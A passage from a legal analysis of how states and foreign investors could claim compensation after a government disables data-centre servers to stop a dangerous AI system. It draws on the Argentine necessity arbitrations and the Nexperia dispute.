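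Schaller's proposal is more limited, as it does not include a new right to enter foreign networks. He wants states that invoke necessity after a serious cyber incident to have duties covering consultation, information exchange, practical cooperation, permanent points of contact and dispute settlement. He names NATO, the European Union, the OSCE (a European security organisation) and FIRST, a global association of incident response teams, as places to develop these duties. A voluntary code might become customary law if states came to regard its rules as binding.

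This fits AI emergencies better because officials could use most of it within six hours. It would need some additions, such as a duty to tell other governments about suspected copies and to put those governments in touch with the developer. It should also include a rule on compensation, because otherwise H would learn promptly about an operation but still bear the loss.

A 2015 report by a UN group of government experts, which Schaller cites, recommends that states not use their emergency response teams for malicious activity. In that spirit, A should keep its response team out of the operation against the servers, because H's engineers will need someone in A they can trust when they take the machines back.

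A voluntary code would not stop a government that wanted a pretext, since it could consult briefly and then act as it had already planned. The code would be more useful between governments like A and H that both want the system stopped. They could agree in advance that H will answer an emergency request within an hour and that A will pay proven losses within a year. A would then know before hour 4 whether H could help, and H would not need to go to court to recover the 400,000 euros it spent on emergency work.

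## Claims by foreign investors who own the data centre

When State A disables the 400 servers, others lose 3 million euros. The company from State I that owns the data centre bears 2 million of that loss. A settlement between A and H might leave the company out, so its lawyers will look for a claim it can bring on its own.

Foreign investors who own the data centre will look first to an investment treaty. In such a treaty, usually between two states, each government promises to treat the other's investors fairly and not to take their property without compensation. If a government breaks either promise, the investor can usually start arbitration against it without the help of the investor's home government, and the arbitrators can order the state to pay.

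### Whether the owner can sue A

A treaty between State I and A will probably not help the owner. The treaty between the United States and Argentina, quoted in IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), covers investment "in the territory of one Party" that investors from the other party own or control. Most investment treaties contain a similar limit. The data centre is in H, so it is not an investment in A, even though A's agency caused the loss.

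The owner could try to get around this limit if it also has a business in A, such as a subsidiary that sells space in the data centre to local companies. The subsidiary is an investment in A, so the owner could claim for the subsidiary's losses. Those would be only a small part of the 2 million euros, and A would reply that an operation against computers in H was not a measure against a sales office in A.

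A state's control of foreign territory can also expose it to treaty claims over property there. After Russia took over Crimea, arbitrators allowed Ukrainian companies to bring such claims against Russia. But Russia governed the peninsula, while A would control 400 computers for less than two days. It would be very hard to argue that this made the computers part of A's territory.

Without a treaty claim, the owner could ask State I for diplomatic protection, in which State I takes up the owner's claim as its own. State I may refuse, for instance to keep good relations with A. The owner would normally have to try A's courts first if they offered an effective remedy. Even if State I could show that A breached an obligation owed to State I, A could plead necessity.

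The owner could sue A in a national court, but a foreign state is generally immune from lawsuits over its sovereign acts. Many countries make an exception for damage to property on their territory. Some of them limit the exception to damage caused by a person who was in the country at the time, and A's operators would have been in A. A has no such immunity in its own courts, though its law may protect its agencies from claims over security operations.

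A private defendant may be easier to sue than a state. The customer who rented the 400 servers probably promised not to run harmful software on them, and the developer may be liable if it was careless. Neither can claim a state's immunity merely because A's agency switched off the machines. However, the customer may have no money to pay damages.

### What H might have done wrong

The data centre is an investment in H, so a treaty between I and H would cover it. The owner must still show that H broke a promise in that treaty.

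If H ordered the shutdown, the order is H's own conduct. If H consented to A's operation, the decision to consent is H's conduct, but the operation itself does not automatically become so. The owner could argue that H treated it unfairly by letting a foreign agency into the data centre's computers without giving the owner a chance to switch them off.

H's consent protects A from H's claims, but H becomes the government that the owner can most easily sue. H would be sensible to consent only if A promises to reimburse whatever H later has to pay the owner.

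If H neither ordered nor allowed the operation, the owner could invoke the promise of "full protection and security", which is common in investment treaties and requires a state to take reasonable care to protect an investment. The claim is weak if H learned of the operation only afterwards. It is stronger if A warned H at hour 2 and H did not tell the owner, but the owner would still have to show that a warning would have reduced its losses.

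H may also face claims from the owner's shareholders. CMS, an American energy company, held slightly less than 30% of an Argentine gas transporter. IISD explains that the committee reviewing CMS's case against Argentina confirmed that a minority shareholder can bring its own claim if the treaty counts shares as investments. A fund from State T that owned 10% of the data centre company might therefore sue H under such a treaty between T and H. Its share of the loss would be about 200,000 euros, probably less than the cost of the arbitration.

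### Five awards from one crisis

If H has to defend itself against an investor's claim, both sides will cite the arbitral awards about Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002. Argentina had privatised its gas industry and attracted foreign investors by letting gas companies calculate their charges in dollars and adjust them every six months in line with US producer prices. In January 2002 an emergency law ended both rights and converted the charges to pesos at one peso to the dollar.

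Several American investors claimed compensation from Argentina under its investment treaty with the United States. Argentina relied on the customary plea of necessity and on Article XI of the treaty. Under Article XI, the treaty does not preclude measures necessary for public order, for a state's duties concerning international peace, or for "its own essential security interests".

| Case | Was Argentina excused? | Award to the investor | Later annulment |
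| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CMS* (2005) | No | 133.2 million dollars | Only on another point |
| *LG&E* (2006) | Yes, for almost 17 months | More than 50 million dollars | None |
| *Enron* (2007) | No | 106.2 million dollars | In 2010, including the order to pay |
| *Sempra* (2007) | No | More than 128 million dollars | In 2010 |
| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | Yes, for most measures | 2.8 million dollars | None |

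The *CMS* tribunal accepted that the crisis was severe but found that Argentina had other ways to respond and had contributed substantially to its own difficulties. It also held that only something like total economic and social collapse could trigger Article XI. However, it said that the crisis should be taken into account in calculating compensation, so even a failed defence can reduce the amount a state owes.

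The *LG&E* tribunal considered the same emergency law and reached a different result. It described unemployment of almost 25%, hospitals short of basic supplies, and riots in which tens of people died. It accepted Argentina's defence for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 and left the investors to bear their losses from that time. Argentina still had to pay for its breaches before and after. The tribunal ordered it to pay more than 50 million dollars, according to the headline of IAReporter's *Looking Back*.

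The tribunals in *Enron* and *Sempra* followed the approach in *CMS*. In *Continental Casualty*, a claim by an American insurer, the tribunal ruled largely for Argentina. It awarded the insurer only a small sum, over treasury bills that Argentina restructured after the worst of the crisis.

Argentina then asked ICSID committees to annul the awards against it. In 2007 the *CMS* committee, whose members included Crawford, found two manifest errors of law. The tribunal had treated the conditions of Article XI as identical to those of the customary plea, and had never examined whether Argentina met the conditions of Article XI itself. The committee said it would have had to reconsider the award if it had been a court of appeal. But it concluded that the tribunal had applied Article XI, though badly, so Argentina still owed 133.2 million dollars.

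The ICSID annulment committee in *Sempra Energy International v. Argentina* considered much the same error and annulled the award. The tribunal had written that it had "no need" to review the case further under Article XI once the customary plea had failed. The committee held that this was a failure to apply the treaty at all. Mondaq describes two divergent views of how far an annulment committee may go, and the distinction is very fine. Two states with equally flawed awards against them can end up with liabilities that differ by more than 100 million dollars because one tribunal stated its reasoning more candidly.

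About a month later, another committee annulled much of the *Enron* award, including its findings on Argentina's defences and liability (IISD, 2010). *Two Takes on the Enron ICSID Annulment Decision* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2010) stresses that this decision was decided on the customary plea of necessity. It is therefore relevant to any state that relies on Article 25, whatever the terms of its treaties.

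### Why similar facts led to opposite results

The *CMS* and *LG&E* tribunals reached different results, but not because they had different evidence about how bad the crisis was. They decided the cases less than 17 months apart, and Judge Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals.

The tribunals disagreed about how close to collapse a state must be to invoke the defence. The *CMS* tribunal looked for an actual collapse, while the *LG&E* tribunal accepted extremely severe crises that threatened one. *LG&E* is more convincing on this point, because a defence available only after a collapse cannot help a government prevent it.

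The *CMS* and *LG&E* tribunals also considered alternatives at different levels of detail. *ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions* (Kurtz, 2007) notes that the *CMS* tribunal listed policies Argentina could have adopted instead, such as switching to the dollar or subsidising the people affected. The *LG&E* tribunal held that an economic recovery package was the only possible response, even though Argentina could have drafted it in several ways.

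A could use the second approach to argue that shutting down the AI system was the only way to protect its hospitals, even though someone else could also have shut it down. That argument would leave out the question that matters most to H, which is whether the owner or H's own authorities could have switched off the servers lawfully. The measure should be described in enough detail to separate lawful options from unlawful ones.

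A should be careful about citing *LG&E* as a case in which the customary plea succeeded. The tribunal excused Argentina under Article XI and said that its analysis of Article 25 supported this result but did not by itself establish the defence. It dealt with most of the customary conditions in a few sentences.

The tribunals had no settled method for interpreting Article XI. Desierto, in *Necessity and "Supplementary Means of Interpretation" for Non-Precluded Measures*, finds that none of *Sempra*, *LG&E*, *CMS* and *Continental Casualty* shows an adequate method under the general rules of treaty interpretation. Her criticism covers awards for and against Argentina, so H could not safely assume a new tribunal would follow either group.

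### How a security clause differs from the customary plea

Article XI and Article 25 both concern emergencies, but if a clause like Article XI applies, the state has not breached the treaty and does not need the defence in Article 25. The *Sempra* committee therefore thought a tribunal should consider the treaty clause first.

| Point | A clause like Article XI | The customary plea in Article 25 |
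| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligations it covers | Only those in the same treaty | Any obligation that does not exclude the plea |
| Danger | The measure must serve public order, peace obligations or essential security | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest |
| Alternatives | The measure must be "necessary" | The act must be the only way |
| The state's own contribution | Not mentioned | Bars the plea if substantial |
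| Compensation | Probably none | Left open |

The meaning of "necessary" is open to dispute. Kurtz explains that the *CMS* committee offered two ways to relate the clause to custom. In the first, the clause is a special rule that displaces custom only where the two conflict, so a tribunal could still apply custom's strict "only way" test. In the second, custom matters only after a breach of the treaty, so the tribunal could develop a milder test, such as whether the state had a less restrictive option or acted proportionately. The milder test suits the treaty better because the two governments could have written "only way" and did not.

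The tribunals also disagreed about compensation. The *CMS* tribunal thought that Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility set the right rule even for a treaty clause. The *LG&E* tribunal said that Article 27 does not specify when a state must pay, and it relied on Article XI to decide that the investors should bear the loss. That result follows from the structure of Article XI, because a state has not breached the treaty when the clause applies and so owes no compensation for a breach.

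Some treaties go further and let a state take measures that "it considers" necessary. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. Argentina argued that Article XI was self-judging even without those words, but the *LG&E* and *Sempra* tribunals disagreed. The *LG&E* tribunal noted that Argentina and the United States signed the treaty in November 1991, and that the United States began to treat such clauses as self-judging only in 1992. The *Sempra* tribunal said that such an exceptional clause would need clear wording.

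The *LG&E* tribunal added that it would still review the government's good faith under a self-judging clause, and that this review would not differ much from its full analysis. The second point seems doubtful, because a government could honestly believe a poor forecast that an AI system would reach the grid in 6 hours. The government would pass a test of good faith, but a tribunal that examined the evidence itself might reject the forecast.

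### Whether necessity works against a private company

Article 25 does not mention companies, so it is unclear how a plea that states make against each other can defeat an investor's claim.

The *Sempra* tribunal did not think that the United States would regard Argentina's plea as a serious impairment of American interests. But it said that investors were the ultimate beneficiaries of the treaty, and that the plea would seriously impair Sempra's own "essential interest". On this approach, the owner of the data centre could argue that its own financial loss prevents H from relying on necessity.

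This argument is too broad, because every investor that brings a claim says it has suffered a serious loss, and necessity would then almost never succeed in investment cases. It also adds investors to Article 25, which protects only other states and the international community. The committee annulled the *Sempra* award for a different reason and so did not correct this passage.

The *CMS* and *LG&E* tribunals considered the plea as a defence to investors' claims without requiring the state to protect the investor's essential interests as well. That is the better approach when the investor relies on a treaty between states, because an investor who benefits from an international obligation can reasonably be subject to the defences to it. The investor's losses still matter when the arbitrators ask whether the state went further than it needed to, and possibly when they decide on compensation.

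If H had signed a contract with the data centre's owner and the owner sued under it in a national court, H would need a defence in the law governing the contract. Article 25 concerns breaches of international obligations, not of ordinary contracts. In a 2007 ruling that Kurtz refers to, Germany's Constitutional Court considered claims by holders of Argentine bonds, which were ordinary contracts. It found no general rule of international law that let a state refuse to pay private creditors by pleading necessity.

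### The dispute over Nexperia

A current dispute in the Netherlands shows how many of these routes an owner may try at once. The Chinese company Wingtech owns the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that in late September 2025 the Dutch government, citing national security, used a 1952 emergency law to limit Wingtech's influence over Nexperia. China responded with export restrictions that disrupted Nexperia's production in Europe.

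In October, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also imposed emergency measures on Nexperia. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, these came from separate proceedings that some of Nexperia's executives had started. The government suspended its order on 19 November after receiving assurances that China would lift the restrictions, but the court proceedings continued. *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that on 11 February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company's management and kept the Chinese chief executive suspended.

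Wingtech wants more than $8 billion from the Netherlands under its treaty with China, according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026). Wolters Kluwer wrote that Wingtech had reportedly filed a notice of arbitration, but in May 2026 Techzine described the company as still preparing its case. Either way, an award that clarifies the law is probably years away.

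Chen and Wang connect the dispute to the debate over indirect expropriation, which occurs when a state leaves the owner with legal title but takes away most of its value. In *LG&E* the arbitrators considered how much value the investor had lost, whether it still controlled the business and how long the measure lasted, and said that an expropriation must generally be permanent. Wingtech has a serious argument about control, but the government's order was in force for less than two months. The court's measures have lasted longer, so Wingtech would have to show which decision caused which part of its loss. Techzine reports that a lawyer doubts Wingtech would recover the full amount.

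If the Netherlands pleaded necessity, Wingtech could also ask why the government suspended its order as part of a diplomatic settlement. The government might answer that the danger had decreased. H should therefore record the technical reasons for ending any emergency measure, since an investor may otherwise argue that the emergency was a bargaining tool.

Wingtech has also sued three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives in Guangdong, according to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government's semiconductor seizure* notes that Chinese courts have no jurisdiction over the Dutch government but could order remedies against Nexperia's operations in China. If State I had a law like China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, the data centre's owner could sue a developer that had helped A enter the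 servers. A company that fears such a lawsuit may hesitate when A asks it for help at hour 0, so A may have to promise to cover its losses.

The dispute grew in November 2026, when Nexperia's lawyers told Wingtech that they had started proceedings in Amsterdam for 2 billion dollars, alleging among other things that Wingtech had built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Later that month, Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported new interim restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia.

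### The owner's claim in the worked case

As the facts stand, A disables the 400 servers from abroad without H's consent. The owner almost certainly has no treaty claim against A, and has only a weak one against H for failing to protect the building. An investment tribunal would never hear A's plea of necessity. The owner has to hope that A pays voluntarily, that State I negotiates on its behalf, or that it can recover its loss from the customer or the developer.

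Now suppose H finds a faster procedure and switches off the 400 servers itself at hour 6. The danger ends at hour 48, but H's officials leave the servers off for another 42 hours while they finish the paperwork. The owner spends 1.2 million euros on repairs and data recovery and loses 0.8 million in rent in each of the two 42-hour periods, so it claims 2.8 million.

The owner would probably lose a claim for expropriation, since 96% of its servers kept running and it got the rest back within four days. It could also argue that H broke the promise of fair treatment. The *CMS* tribunal read that promise as requiring a stable legal framework, but in that case Argentina had dismantled specific guarantees that had persuaded investors to come. The owner's case is much weaker than the investor's in *CMS* unless H had promised never to interrupt the data centre's business.

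H's best answer is that it did nothing wrong. The *LG&E* tribunal accepted that a state may take measures for the general welfare without paying compensation, unless they are obviously disproportionate to the need. Switching off 4% of a building's servers to stop an attack on 30 hospitals seems proportionate. Cutting off the whole building would be harder for H to defend, as it would be for A.

H's defence would be weaker if it had to rely on a clause like Article XI, which protects a state's "own" essential security interests, because the hospitals are in A. H could invoke public order, but a tribunal might ask whether the disorder was in H. The customary plea has a similar problem, since a state probably cannot base it on a danger to another individual state. Both defences would be weaker if H acted only to help A, so H would need evidence that the system also threatened people or services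 in H.

| How the tribunal might rule | What H owes, in millions of euros |
| --- | --- |
| The first 42 hours were lawful regulation, and the delay was a breach | 0.8 |
| A security clause covers the first 42 hours, as in *LG&E* | 0.8 |
| The customary plea covers the first 42 hours, but H must compensate for them | 2.8 |
| H has no defence | 2.8 |

H could avoid the first two bills by returning the servers at hour 48. The sums are small for an investment arbitration, which can cost each side millions in fees, so the owner would probably accept a reasonable offer from H. If H had been acting at A's request, it could then ask A to reimburse it.
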